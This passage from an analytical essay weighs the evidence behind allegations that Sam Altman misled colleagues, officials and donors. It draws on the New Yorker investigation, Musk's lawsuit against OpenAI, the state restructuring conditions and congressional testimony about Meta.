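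PC Gamer reported that OpenAI calls the article's account "ridiculous" and says the ideas were about encouraging cooperation between nations. Brockman says he was not serious, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, which quotes the article at length. Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that the company had also said it was talking about giving the technology to other countries, not selling it. These answers are somewhat at odds, because sharing technology to promote cooperation would be a serious proposal, while Brockman's answer suggests he was speaking loosely.

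The evidence that executives went beyond brainstorming is fairly good. The reporters cite several people involved and documents from the time, and say executives seemed to grow more excited about the idea. A junior researcher remembered hearing the plan at a company meeting and thinking it was insane. Executives also discussed it with at least one potential donor. The evidence that OpenAI adopted the plan is much weaker. Neither the passages Mowshowitz quotes nor the reporters' radio interview mentions a board vote, a budget or anyone assigned to carry it out.

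There is no sign that OpenAI took the plan to a foreign government, and Farrow told WNYC Studios that it was never carried out. As someone outside the company, the potential donor could be a valuable witness to whether executives had presented the plan as a real proposal.

Executives allegedly abandoned the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thinks Altman worried more about losing staff than about causing a war between great powers, but even a complete set of documents might not settle what Altman's motives were.

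Some details changed as others retold the story. Landymore wrote that OpenAI dropped the plan months later, after employees threatened to quit. The New Yorker wrote that they "talked about quitting" and that the plan ended "later that month", apparently the month when executives spoke to the donor. Farrow himself said on the radio that people had threatened to quit. It is unclear how long the plan lasted, which matters because an idea dropped within weeks looks more like the brainstorming that OpenAI describes.

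*Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses the plan as a national security concern, separately from possible fraud. The separation seems right, since the reporters do not allege that OpenAI used the plan to lie to a government.

### What Altman told officials

Another of the article's allegations is closer to a claim of deception. In the summer of 2017, Altman allegedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project", a huge effort to build AI that could do any intellectual work a person can. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. When officials asked for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." He allegedly repeated the claim at later meetings and told one official he would follow up with evidence, but never did.

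Altman says he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly this way, so he may still have said something similar. He might have been exaggerating China's national plan, published in July 2017, to lead the world in AI by 2030. But a published industrial strategy is very different from a crash programme, and officials deciding whether to spend billions would have needed to know which he meant.

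One official who looked into the claim told the reporters that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Landymore wrote that the official had concluded Altman made it all up, but the quotation doesn't go that far, because a person can use a rumour he believes in a sales pitch. To show that Altman lied, investigators would need his exact words and evidence of what he had heard. Official notes of the meetings might record his words, but they could well be classified. A prosecution is very unlikely this long afterwards, because the usual federal time limit for charging someone with making a false statement is five years.

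Marantz said Biden administration officials told the reporters that Altman had urged them to regulate AI more heavily. Within days of Donald Trump's return to office, Altman was promoting rapid expansion. This shift may not show insincerity, since people change their minds and companies adapt to new governments. Stronger evidence would be OpenAI opposing regulation while Altman was still asking for it. According to Mowshowitz, the article also describes OpenAI quietly lobbying against bills that largely matched what Altman had requested in public. But a company may want a particular rule and object to something else in the bill, so a reader would have to compare OpenAI's lobbying with the text of each bill.

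In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Marantz said that Altman publicly supported Anthropic's limits while privately negotiating for the same contract. If so, the public and OpenAI's staff may have had reason to feel misled, but the Pentagon, as the other party to the negotiations, did not.

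In their radio interview, the reporters described OpenAI's dealings with Gulf governments as risky but did not accuse the company of lying to them. Marantz said that a data centre under construction in the United Arab Emirates would cover seven times the area of Central Park and need roughly as much power as Miami. Critics in the industry and in national security fear that such projects could give an autocratic government too much control over powerful technology. Farrow acknowledged that Silicon Valley companies routinely raise money in the Middle East, but said Altman's plans had caused more complaints than most.

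### How the reporters tested the accounts

Investigative reporters look for people who were present and for documents that support or contradict them. Farrow and Marantz drew on memos that Ilya Sutskever, then a director of OpenAI, compiled before the board dismissed Altman in 2023, and on notes that Dario Amodei kept while he worked at the company. The New Yorker's fact-checkers, who work separately from its writers, normally go back to the sources, check the text against notes and documents, and put the claims to the people the article criticises.

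Farrow said he talked to Altman more than a dozen times. He told The Verge that after hearing Altman's side he left some material out, including some that might have been true but was sensational. The reporters also spent months investigating lurid allegations about Altman's private life and found no evidence for them. Farrow said that rivals, including intermediaries of Elon Musk, were pushing these claims hard. The reporters published the fact that they had found nothing, which suggests they were not only trying to damage Altman, since they could have left the rumours unaddressed.

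A company asked for its side may produce a document that conflicts with the reporters' evidence. When OpenAI created a profit-making arm, director Holden Karnofsky objected that the deal undervalued the nonprofit and, according to notes from the time, voted against it. A lawyer for the board allegedly warned that his dissent might invite further investigation, and the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI gave the reporters the minutes and said that several employees remembered him abstaining. Minutes are usually better evidence than notes, but they cannot settle whether they are accurate. It would help to know who wrote the notes and whether they were written during the meeting. The accuracy of the minutes could also matter to officials, since anyone checking whether the nonprofit had received a fair price would probably have relied on them.

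The reporters also say that WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal, gave its findings orally and never wrote a report. OpenAI published only a short summary of the review. If the reporters are right, an investigator would have to start from the lawyers' notes and question the people the firm interviewed. Altman told the reporters he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". If even one of those directors missed the briefings, Altman was wrong, but that would not prove he lied. Farrow conceded that Altman might have been misinformed.

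Libel law gives publishers another reason to be careful. But a public figure in the United States can win a libel suit only by proving that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Even a person with a good factual rebuttal might decide not to sue, so the absence of a lawsuit is weak evidence that an article is accurate.

### What readers cannot check

An accurate quotation can still give a false impression. The reporters asked to interview OpenAI researchers working on "existential safety", and a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." It sounds as if nobody at OpenAI was trying to prevent a catastrophe. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the company's alignment team still existed and was one of its largest research programmes. Mowshowitz pointed out that "existential safety" is not a standard term, though he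 thought the representative should have understood it. Without the rest of the conversation, readers cannot tell whether the representative was dismissing the subject or confused by the phrase.

The choice of incidents matters even more because both reporters say they found no smoking gun. They describe many small alleged deceptions that together persuaded colleagues not to trust Altman. Asking a hundred people about any chief executive's honesty will probably produce some stories of broken promises. To judge these accounts, readers would need to know how many people had no such story, and how many stories a similar search would produce about another executive. Farrow said that a significant majority of the people they interviewed were concerned about Altman's honesty. That makes it less likely that the reporters selected a few unusual complaints, although they also chose whom to interview.

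It is also hard to tell whether sources are independent. In 2023 OpenAI promised its new safety team, superalignment, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the reporters that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. Each of them might have seen the allocations, or all four might have learned the figure from the same colleague, in which case their four accounts would be little better evidence than one.

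The two percentages are also not directly comparable. OpenAI was acquiring more computing power, so 20% of what it had in mid-2023 would have become a smaller share of its total. That growth alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the total would have had to grow tenfold to turn 20% into 2%, and OpenAI dissolved the team within a year. However, OpenAI had promised the computing power over four years, so it could argue that most was still to come. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the allegation that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told the team's co-leader, Jan Leike, that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it reserved better hardware for profitable work. Its allocation records, which readers do not have, could settle much of this.

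The New Yorker knows who its unnamed sources are and can judge whether they were in a position to know what they described. Readers have only a short description, such as "a person with direct knowledge", and cannot check whether that person had quarrelled with Altman or stood to gain from his removal. In court, opposing lawyers can ask a witness about such things, as lawyers have since done with some of the people in the article.

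### The interests of the sources and of OpenAI

Many of Altman's named critics could gain if OpenAI suffers. Amodei runs Anthropic, Clark works there, and Leike joined it after leaving OpenAI. Sutskever and Murati have founded AI companies of their own. Karnofsky is Amodei's brother-in-law. Hedley did not leave to join a competitor, but he co-wrote a letter urging state attorneys general to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring, according to Lawfare's *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI’s Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*. He had therefore publicly opposed the company's plans before the article appeared.

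Loyalty to Anthropic could have influenced which old records people kept and later shared, but not what anyone wrote in 2017, because the company did not exist yet.

Amodei's notes show what he thought at the time, but he made them during a worsening quarrel with Altman. He says that in 2019 he found a provision in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft that let Microsoft block mergers, and that Altman denied it was there until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this. The contract could prove that the provision existed, but not that Altman denied it. The colleague who allegedly confirmed the provision to Altman would be a better witness to the denial.

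Farrow said that sources who were at first wary of being quoted became much more willing to speak openly over the eighteen months of reporting. They may have felt safer once others had spoken. They may also have become more critical as OpenAI lost ground to competitors, and people sometimes remember old disputes differently once they know how things turned out.

OpenAI had strong reasons to deny the allegations, because it had just raised about $122 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Brockman was also defending himself, since the reporters attributed the countries plan to him.

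The New Yorker's owner, Condé Nast, has a business deal with OpenAI, as the magazine's editor, David Remnick, told his radio audience. If the deal affected the article, it probably made the magazine more cautious about criticising OpenAI. Farrow belongs to a class of authors suing Anthropic over its use of their books, so he has no obvious reason to favour OpenAI's rival.

### Criticism of the article and the replies

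Reviewers argued more about the article's framing than about its facts. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) praised it as "meticulously researched and sourced". *Sam Altman profile misses the mark* (2026) complained that it contained very little new and treated its real news as background to the story of Altman's dismissal. The complaint that little was new matters to anyone counting sources, because a familiar story may come from the same people as before.

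Mowshowitz thought the article was mostly fair but sometimes written to make things look suspicious, and he would have cut several passages. He is a harsh critic of Altman, so he had little reason to invent this objection. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm that Altman used to run, disputed the article's account of how Altman left the firm. Mowshowitz answered that Graham had misdescribed the article and had not contradicted it.

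Altman called the article "incendiary" in a blog post after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He wrote that someone had told him the article made things more dangerous for him, and that he had underestimated the power of words. That concern is serious, but it does not help readers judge the article's accuracy. In the same post he said he was not proud of being conflict-averse or of how he had handled the dispute with the former board. These admissions support part of the article's portrait of him, but he did not admit to lying.

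Farrow denied that he had written a hit piece. He said he did not come away thinking of Altman as a villain, and that Altman often believes what he is saying at the time. If Farrow is right about Altman's beliefs, that weakens any allegation of fraud, because fraud requires more than a false statement.

### The OpenAI Files

Ten months before the New Yorker article, two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published The OpenAI Files, a collection of legal complaints, open letters, press reports and social media posts about OpenAI's leadership, governance and safety culture, along with calls for reform. Nolan (2025) noted in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the material had already appeared in the press. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment.

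The collection is easier to check than the New Yorker investigation because it draws largely on public material. A reader can look up a lawsuit or an open letter and see whether the compilers described it fairly. Putting dated statements side by side can also reveal contradictions that were easy to miss when the statements were years apart. But the compilers were arguing for reform, and collecting old reports does not make those reports more reliable.

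Repeated reporting of a single remark can look like corroboration. Sutskever allegedly said that Altman should not have his finger on the button for artificial general intelligence. The journalist Karen Hao reported this in The Atlantic, Nolan repeated it in her article about The OpenAI Files, and Farrow and Marantz quoted it again in 2026. All three articles report the same man's opinion. Farrow and Marantz may have confirmed the words from Sutskever's memos or another witness, which would make it more likely that he said them, but not that he was right about Altman. Leike's complaint that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products" is easier to trace because he posted it on X under his own name.

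## Sworn testimony in court and in Congress

Journalists had already reported Sutskever's doubts about Altman when lawyers in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI first questioned Sutskever about them under oath, in October 2025. Sutskever stood by his view that Altman had lied. He also said most of his evidence had come from one colleague and that he had not checked it with the people it concerned.

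An oath is useful because a witness who knowingly lies about something material can go to prison. It does little to prevent honest mistakes or answers that are true but misleading. A lawyer asked Samuel Bronston, a film producer, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one, which was true, and left out his own. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction, reasoning that a lawyer who gets an evasive answer should ask again.

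Each side in a lawsuit can also demand the other's documents and cross-examine its witnesses. Cross-examination is good at showing how a witness came to know something, but it cannot recover a conversation that nobody recorded. Lawyers mostly ask about what helps their own client.

### The brief by twelve former employees

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In his lawsuit, he claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked the judge to hear from them too (Goldman, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, 2025). The law professor Lawrence Lessig filed their amicus brief, which lets people outside a lawsuit offer the court information or arguments. Most of the twelve, who included Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had worked on AI safety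 or policy.

The former employees opposed OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The plan at the time would have reduced the nonprofit that controlled the business to a shareholder. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, they argued that they had joined because the nonprofit was in charge, and that OpenAI had used this to recruit people who worried about safety. Some had reportedly turned down offers from Google or Anthropic.

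The former employees also relied on a promise in OpenAI's charter that if another safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. They thought a company controlled by its shareholders would race to catch up instead.

According to NBC San Diego, Lessig wrote that the change would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders". The brief did not mainly accuse OpenAI of cheating its investors, some of whom had made their funding conditional on OpenAI completing the change.

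One of the twelve, the researcher Todor Markov, added a three-page declaration. He called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much Altman knew of the exit agreements. He also said OpenAI had used the charter as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff.

Markov could say from his own knowledge what Altman had told employees. He inferred that it was a lie, partly from documents that carried Altman's signature, and anyone who reads them can judge the inference. His claim about the charter is much harder to support, because Altman might have lied about the exit agreements in 2024 even if OpenAI's founders had sincerely meant the charter.

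Markov had moved to Anthropic, which could benefit if OpenAI lost. But he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, so he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. That makes it less likely that he was acting for gain. The other signatories' holdings are not public.

OpenAI did not respond directly to what Markov said about Altman. It said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that it was adopting the same structure as Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked.

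Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief, saying that it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before her. Even an accepted brief is not evidence, because nobody has cross-examined the people behind it. Markov's declaration was closer to evidence, but a court would normally want him questioned before relying on his word to find that someone had lied.

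In the brief, twelve named people gave the same reason for joining OpenAI. Their offer letters and emails from recruiters could show what the company had promised them. One of the twelve, Rosie Campbell, eventually testified at the trial when Musk's lawyers called her. Piedmont Exedra reported that her testimony suggested the company was not properly fulfilling its mission.

Musk's early evidence had done little better than the brief. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before the trial. She found that his evidence included hearsay and press reports, some of which OpenAI's side had directly contradicted in sworn declarations, according to Local News Matters. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported that she sent his main claims to a jury in January 2026. That decision meant there was enough evidence for a jury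 to consider, and did not imply that she believed him.

### What Murati, Sutskever and the former directors said

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 6 May the jury watched a recording of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", and that he had at times been deceptive with her and others. She also said he had set executives against one another and undermined her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

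Murati knew first-hand what Altman had said to her, but she would often have had to learn from colleagues what he had said to them. The claim that he contradicted himself therefore depends partly on their accounts, unless messages record what he said to both her and them.

She also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the board to explain more fully why it was dismissing him. She feared that the company would fall apart. This is consistent with her criticism, since an executive can distrust her boss and still think that removing him overnight would be a disaster. It also makes her harder to dismiss as an enemy of Altman's, even though she now runs a competing company.

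Sutskever confirmed on the stand on 11 May that he had told the board of a "consistent pattern of lying" and had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the board acted, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The transcript of his earlier deposition, published online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, gives more detail about his evidence. In a deposition, lawyers question a witness under oath before the trial, usually for up to seven hours.

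Sutskever had sent a 52-page memo to three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, in a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Murati had supplied most or all of the memo's many screenshots of messages, so the directors saw mainly what she had kept and chosen to share.

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever where some of his claims had come from. He had written that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was describing a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but he had never asked Lightcap about it. Murati was also his only source for a claim that the payments company Stripe had, in effect, fired Brockman.

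Sutskever's memo also alleged that Altman lied to Murati about Jason Kwon's opinion of the "DSB", the deployment safety board that reviewed models before release. Eddy asked whether the board had reviewed the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, and Sutskever didn't know. He had not talked to Kwon, and said he had once thought he knew whether Altman supported the review but now realised he hadn't known. Murati and Kwon could each describe their own conversations with Altman, and the safety board's records should show whether it reviewed the model.

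When asked why he had not talked to the people he named, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and described second-hand knowledge as an invitation to investigate further. He did not withdraw the memo, and when Eddy asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view, he said no. His answers show that he had not checked several of the memo's claims, but not that those claims were false.

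Sutskever had more direct knowledge of one episode. He said that Altman had told him and a colleague named Jakub conflicting things about how the company would be run, though he had heard only one of the two accounts from Altman himself. Eddy asked whether he saw this as lying, and Sutskever's lawyer objected before he answered. A manager who tells two people different things may be lying to one of them, or he may have changed his mind between the conversations.

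Sutskever's lawyer had told him not to reveal the value of his OpenAI shares, but at the trial he put it at about $7 billion. He also thought that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. The shares and the fees gave him reasons to protect the company, which makes his criticism of it more credible. His own start-up, Safe Superintelligence, gave him a smaller reason to harm it.

Toner testified by video that the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause". Click2Houston (2026) reported that the pattern concerned Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. She said one starting point was when Sutskever came to her with his concerns.

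Murati supplied much of the memo's material to Sutskever, who passed it to Toner and the other directors, so Murati, Sutskever and Toner do not provide three independent accounts of everything in it. But Toner and McCauley had also dealt with Altman themselves, and as directors they knew first-hand what he had told the board.

Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board. This is easier to check than a claim about Altman's character, because every director at the time would know whether anyone had told them, and their emails might show it. The claim is worth checking because Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

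Eddy also asked about Toner's connections to Anthropic. Sutskever said that on the weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. He did not know which side had proposed it. He said these talks took place after the board's vote, so they are weak evidence of why Toner voted to dismiss Altman.

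### How Altman answered

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, began cross-examining Altman on 12 May by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman replied "I think so", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), or "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Press reports disagree more seriously about Murati. Bloomberg wrote that she had accused Musk of "creating chaos" among executives, while Khaleej Times, which quoted her at more length, wrote that she had accused Altman. Khaleej Times is almost certainly right, though the court's transcript would be a safer source for her words.

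Molo listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had said under oath that Altman lied, misled or deceived people. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it. He would not concede that the board had dismissed him for lying, and instead blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

Molo also had a message that Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Altman during negotiations in 2017. They told him that they did not trust his judgements throughout the process and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. Because the message was written at the time, it shows that two colleagues doubted him six years before the board acted. But they did not accuse him of a particular lie in it, and both went on working with him for years.

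### What donors and investors were told

Musk, who had donated to OpenAI, testified that he knew about early discussions of a for-profit company but that Altman had reassured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Altman testified that neither he nor the other founders had promised Musk never to create a for-profit subsidiary. He also said that Musk had been willing to have one in 2017 as long as Musk controlled it.

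Both accounts may be partly true. Altman could have told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and meant that the nonprofit would own a business. The exact words matter a great deal, and the two men had good reasons to remember them differently.

In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his private journal that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it was planning to become a benefit corporation months later, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Gonzalez Rogers cited the entry when she sent the case to trial. The entry is strong evidence of what Brockman was thinking, because he was not writing for an audience. To show that he or Altman had deceived Musk, a court would also need to know what they told Musk around that time and whether Musk was still giving money because of it.

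There was much less evidence about investors. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called his company's investment in OpenAI a "calculated risk". Microsoft was a defendant in the case, and Nadella does not appear to have accused OpenAI of misleading it. The other former executives and directors do not appear to have testified that Altman lied to an investor.

The questions about Altman's conflicts of interest come closest to an investor's concerns. Molo challenged him about OpenAI's dealings with companies Altman had invested in. Altman answered that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stayed out of decisions where appropriate. Board minutes and disclosure forms could confirm or contradict his answer for each deal.

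### A verdict about dates

On 18 May nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They deliberated for less than two hours, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have disagreed with it. She accepted its verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

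The deadlines come from limitation periods, which set how long a person has to sue. Musk had three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He filed the federal case on 5 August 2024 and amended it on 14 November, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). The cut-off dates were therefore August 2021 for breach of trust and August 2022 for unjust enrichment. A third claim, that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust, had a cut-off of November 2021. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gave the same three dates.

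Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only later. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the company had publicly created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and taken $1 billion from Microsoft that year. The jurors agreed with OpenAI that the alleged harm had occurred before the cutoff dates.

The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about whether Musk had sued within the limitation periods, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether Altman and Brockman had broken one. A defendant can win on this ground whether or not the allegations are true.

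A verdict on the merits might not have settled whether the testimony about Altman's candour was true either. Musk's lawyers used that testimony mainly to persuade jurors not to believe Altman. The jurors could have accepted all of Murati's evidence and still decided that OpenAI had promised Musk nothing, or ruled for Musk based on documents without deciding whether Altman had lied to Murati.

Both sides responded to the jury's finding with claims that the jury had not decided. Musk wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor.

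Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle because when the time to sue ran out was a question of fact, and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. If Musk won the appeal, the likely result would be another hearing in the lower court, not a ruling that OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

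There appears to be no appeal ruling yet. The Ninth Circuit appeal by Musk's company xAI, which International Business Times reported in July, concerns a separate lawsuit in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

State attorneys general had more power over OpenAI's nonprofit than Musk did, because they enforce charity law. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so it needed to satisfy both states. In April 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf. OpenAI notified the court of this decision in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

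The two attorneys general allowed the restructuring to go ahead in October 2025, after OpenAI agreed to conditions. Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement that she did not object.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the new public benefit corporation. Those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the corporation's. Most of the other directors served on both boards at the time, and OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two foundation directors would not sit on the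 corporation's board.

About two weeks after the twelve approached the court, a group of former employees and outside experts published an open letter to the two attorneys general opposing the original plan. Fortune reported that the signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general's offices.

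The order of events makes it plausible that the former employees helped change the plan. But Bonta and Jennings were already examining it, and many charities had also objected. Neither attorney general appears to have publicly credited the former employees. The former employees also did not get everything they might have wanted, because OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits that Altman had described to the Senate in 2023.

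The conditions replaced some of the charter's vague language with duties that an official can check. If OpenAI released a model after the safety committee had told it to stop, an employee could report a definite breach. In setting the conditions and letting the restructuring proceed, the attorneys general did not find that OpenAI had misled anyone or that it had kept its earlier promises.

### Sarah Wynn-Williams's testimony about Meta

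The best-known congressional testimony by a former employee of one of these companies is about Meta. Sarah Wynn-Williams worked on global policy at Facebook, as Meta was then called, from 2011 until the company dismissed her in 2017. On 9 April 2025 she testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. She alleged that executives had secretly worked with the Chinese Communist Party to get Facebook into China and had misled Congress, investors and the public about it.

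She said that Facebook had built censorship tools for China and had been willing to give the Chinese government access to users' data. She also said that, starting in 2015, executives had briefed Chinese officials on new technologies, including AI, to help China compete with American companies. She drew a "straight line" from those briefings to reports that China was using Meta's Llama models to develop military AI.

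Her claims about Facebook's plans have the best support. She worked at the company at the time and had internal documents, some of which Hawley displayed at the hearing. The Washington Post had reported on others the month before, after seeing a 78-page complaint she filed with the SEC in 2024. According to the Post, those documents described a system for detecting and removing banned content, with a "chief editor" who could decide what to take down.

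The "straight line" claim is much weaker. Meta released the first Llama model in 2023, six years after Wynn-Williams left, so she had no inside knowledge of how anyone in China came to use it. Chinese researchers did not need a briefing from 2015, because they could download the model from the internet. The earlier briefings may still have been improper, depending on whether executives told officials about published research or gave them trade secrets.

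Meta called Wynn-Williams's testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". It said that its interest in China had been public for years and that it does not operate its services there today, but it did not deny in that reply that it had once planned to. Meta earned about $18 billion in 2024 from Chinese companies that advertise to people in other countries, so Wynn-Williams could describe a large Chinese business while Meta said that it had no services in China. Investors could find that revenue in Meta's annual report.

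Her allegation that Facebook misled Congress is more specific. After Mark Zuckerberg testified in 2018, Facebook told senators in writing that it could not know exactly how China would apply its laws on content, because the country had blocked Facebook since 2009. Wynn-Williams argues in her SEC complaint that this answer was misleading because the company had spent years discussing the subject with Chinese officials. Investigators could compare the answer with records of those discussions. Even if it was false, the usual five-year limit for prosecuting someone over it had passed before she testified.

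Meanwhile, Meta was trying to stop her from promoting *Careless People*, her book about the company. In March 2025 an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it and disparaging Meta, because she had probably broken a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. The arbitrator did not decide whether her claims were true, and such a decision would not have been an official finding anyway, because he was enforcing a private contract.

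Hawley said at the hearing that Meta was threatening her with $50,000 in damages for each violation. Meta said it did not dispute her right to testify to Congress. But she could have faced a claim for repeating the same criticism in an interview, so reporters and other outsiders had less chance to question her about it.

Earlier that month, Hawley and two other senators had asked Meta for records of its plans for China. Neither Congress nor the SEC appears to have published a finding on her allegations since.

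### A hearing compared with a trial

Hawley's subcommittee heard from Wynn-Williams alone. Nobody representing Meta could ask her which briefings she had attended, who else was there, or which claims she knew only from documents. Senators usually have a few minutes each for questions, and those who agree with a witness tend to invite her to say more. If Sutskever had presented his memo at a similar hearing, the public might have learned of the alleged pattern of lying without learning how much of it he had heard from Murati.

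A congressional committee can hear evidence that a court would exclude, including hearsay and testimony about events too old for a lawsuit. This helped Wynn-Williams, who described events from up to ten years earlier. A committee can also subpoena documents. But it doesn't have to reach a conclusion, and its members may lose interest once media coverage ends.

A trial forces both sides to produce evidence on the same questions and normally ends in a decision, though that decision may be about a different question, as Musk's case showed. The parties can settle before anyone testifies or keep documents confidential. The lawyers in Musk's case initially treated Sutskever's deposition as highly confidential.

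In May 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he had no equity in OpenAI. The senators did not press him about indirect holdings. Three years later, Molo challenged that answer in court, and Altman confirmed that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator. He may have thought the senators were asking only about shares in his own name. They could have found out about the stake in 2023 by asking one more question, but it may have been too small to matter to them.

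## Disputes over why an employee was dismissed

A lawsuit over a dismissal also produces sworn evidence about a company. But the court has to decide why a manager dismissed the employee, and it may never decide whether the company did what the employee reported. Devin Kim's suit against xAI is one example. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 has so far produced only statements from the two sides, with no sworn evidence.

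### How courts decide a retaliation claim

Wallen Lawson sold paint for the manufacturer PPG. He said his supervisor told him to deliberately tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a shop. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline, and PPG later dismissed him, saying he had missed his sales targets. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court settled what each side must prove under section 1102.5, the state's main whistleblower law.

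As under Sarbanes-Oxley, the employee has to show only that his report contributed to his dismissal. The company then has the heavier burden of proving that it would have dismissed him anyway. PPG had to show that it would have dismissed Lawson for missing his targets even if he had never called the hotline, not just that he had missed them.

An employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley also does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate, as the US Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024).

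Managers rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for complaining, so courts look at the timing of the dismissal, whether the company's explanation has changed, and how it treated other people who did the same thing. Messages from before the complaint are especially useful because they show whether the manager already wanted to dismiss the employee.

Lawson could have won if he reasonably believed that paint was being mistinted, even if he had misunderstood his supervisor and it never happened. Even with a video of the mistinting, he could have lost if PPG had decided to close his sales territory before he called the hotline.

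### Kim's case against xAI

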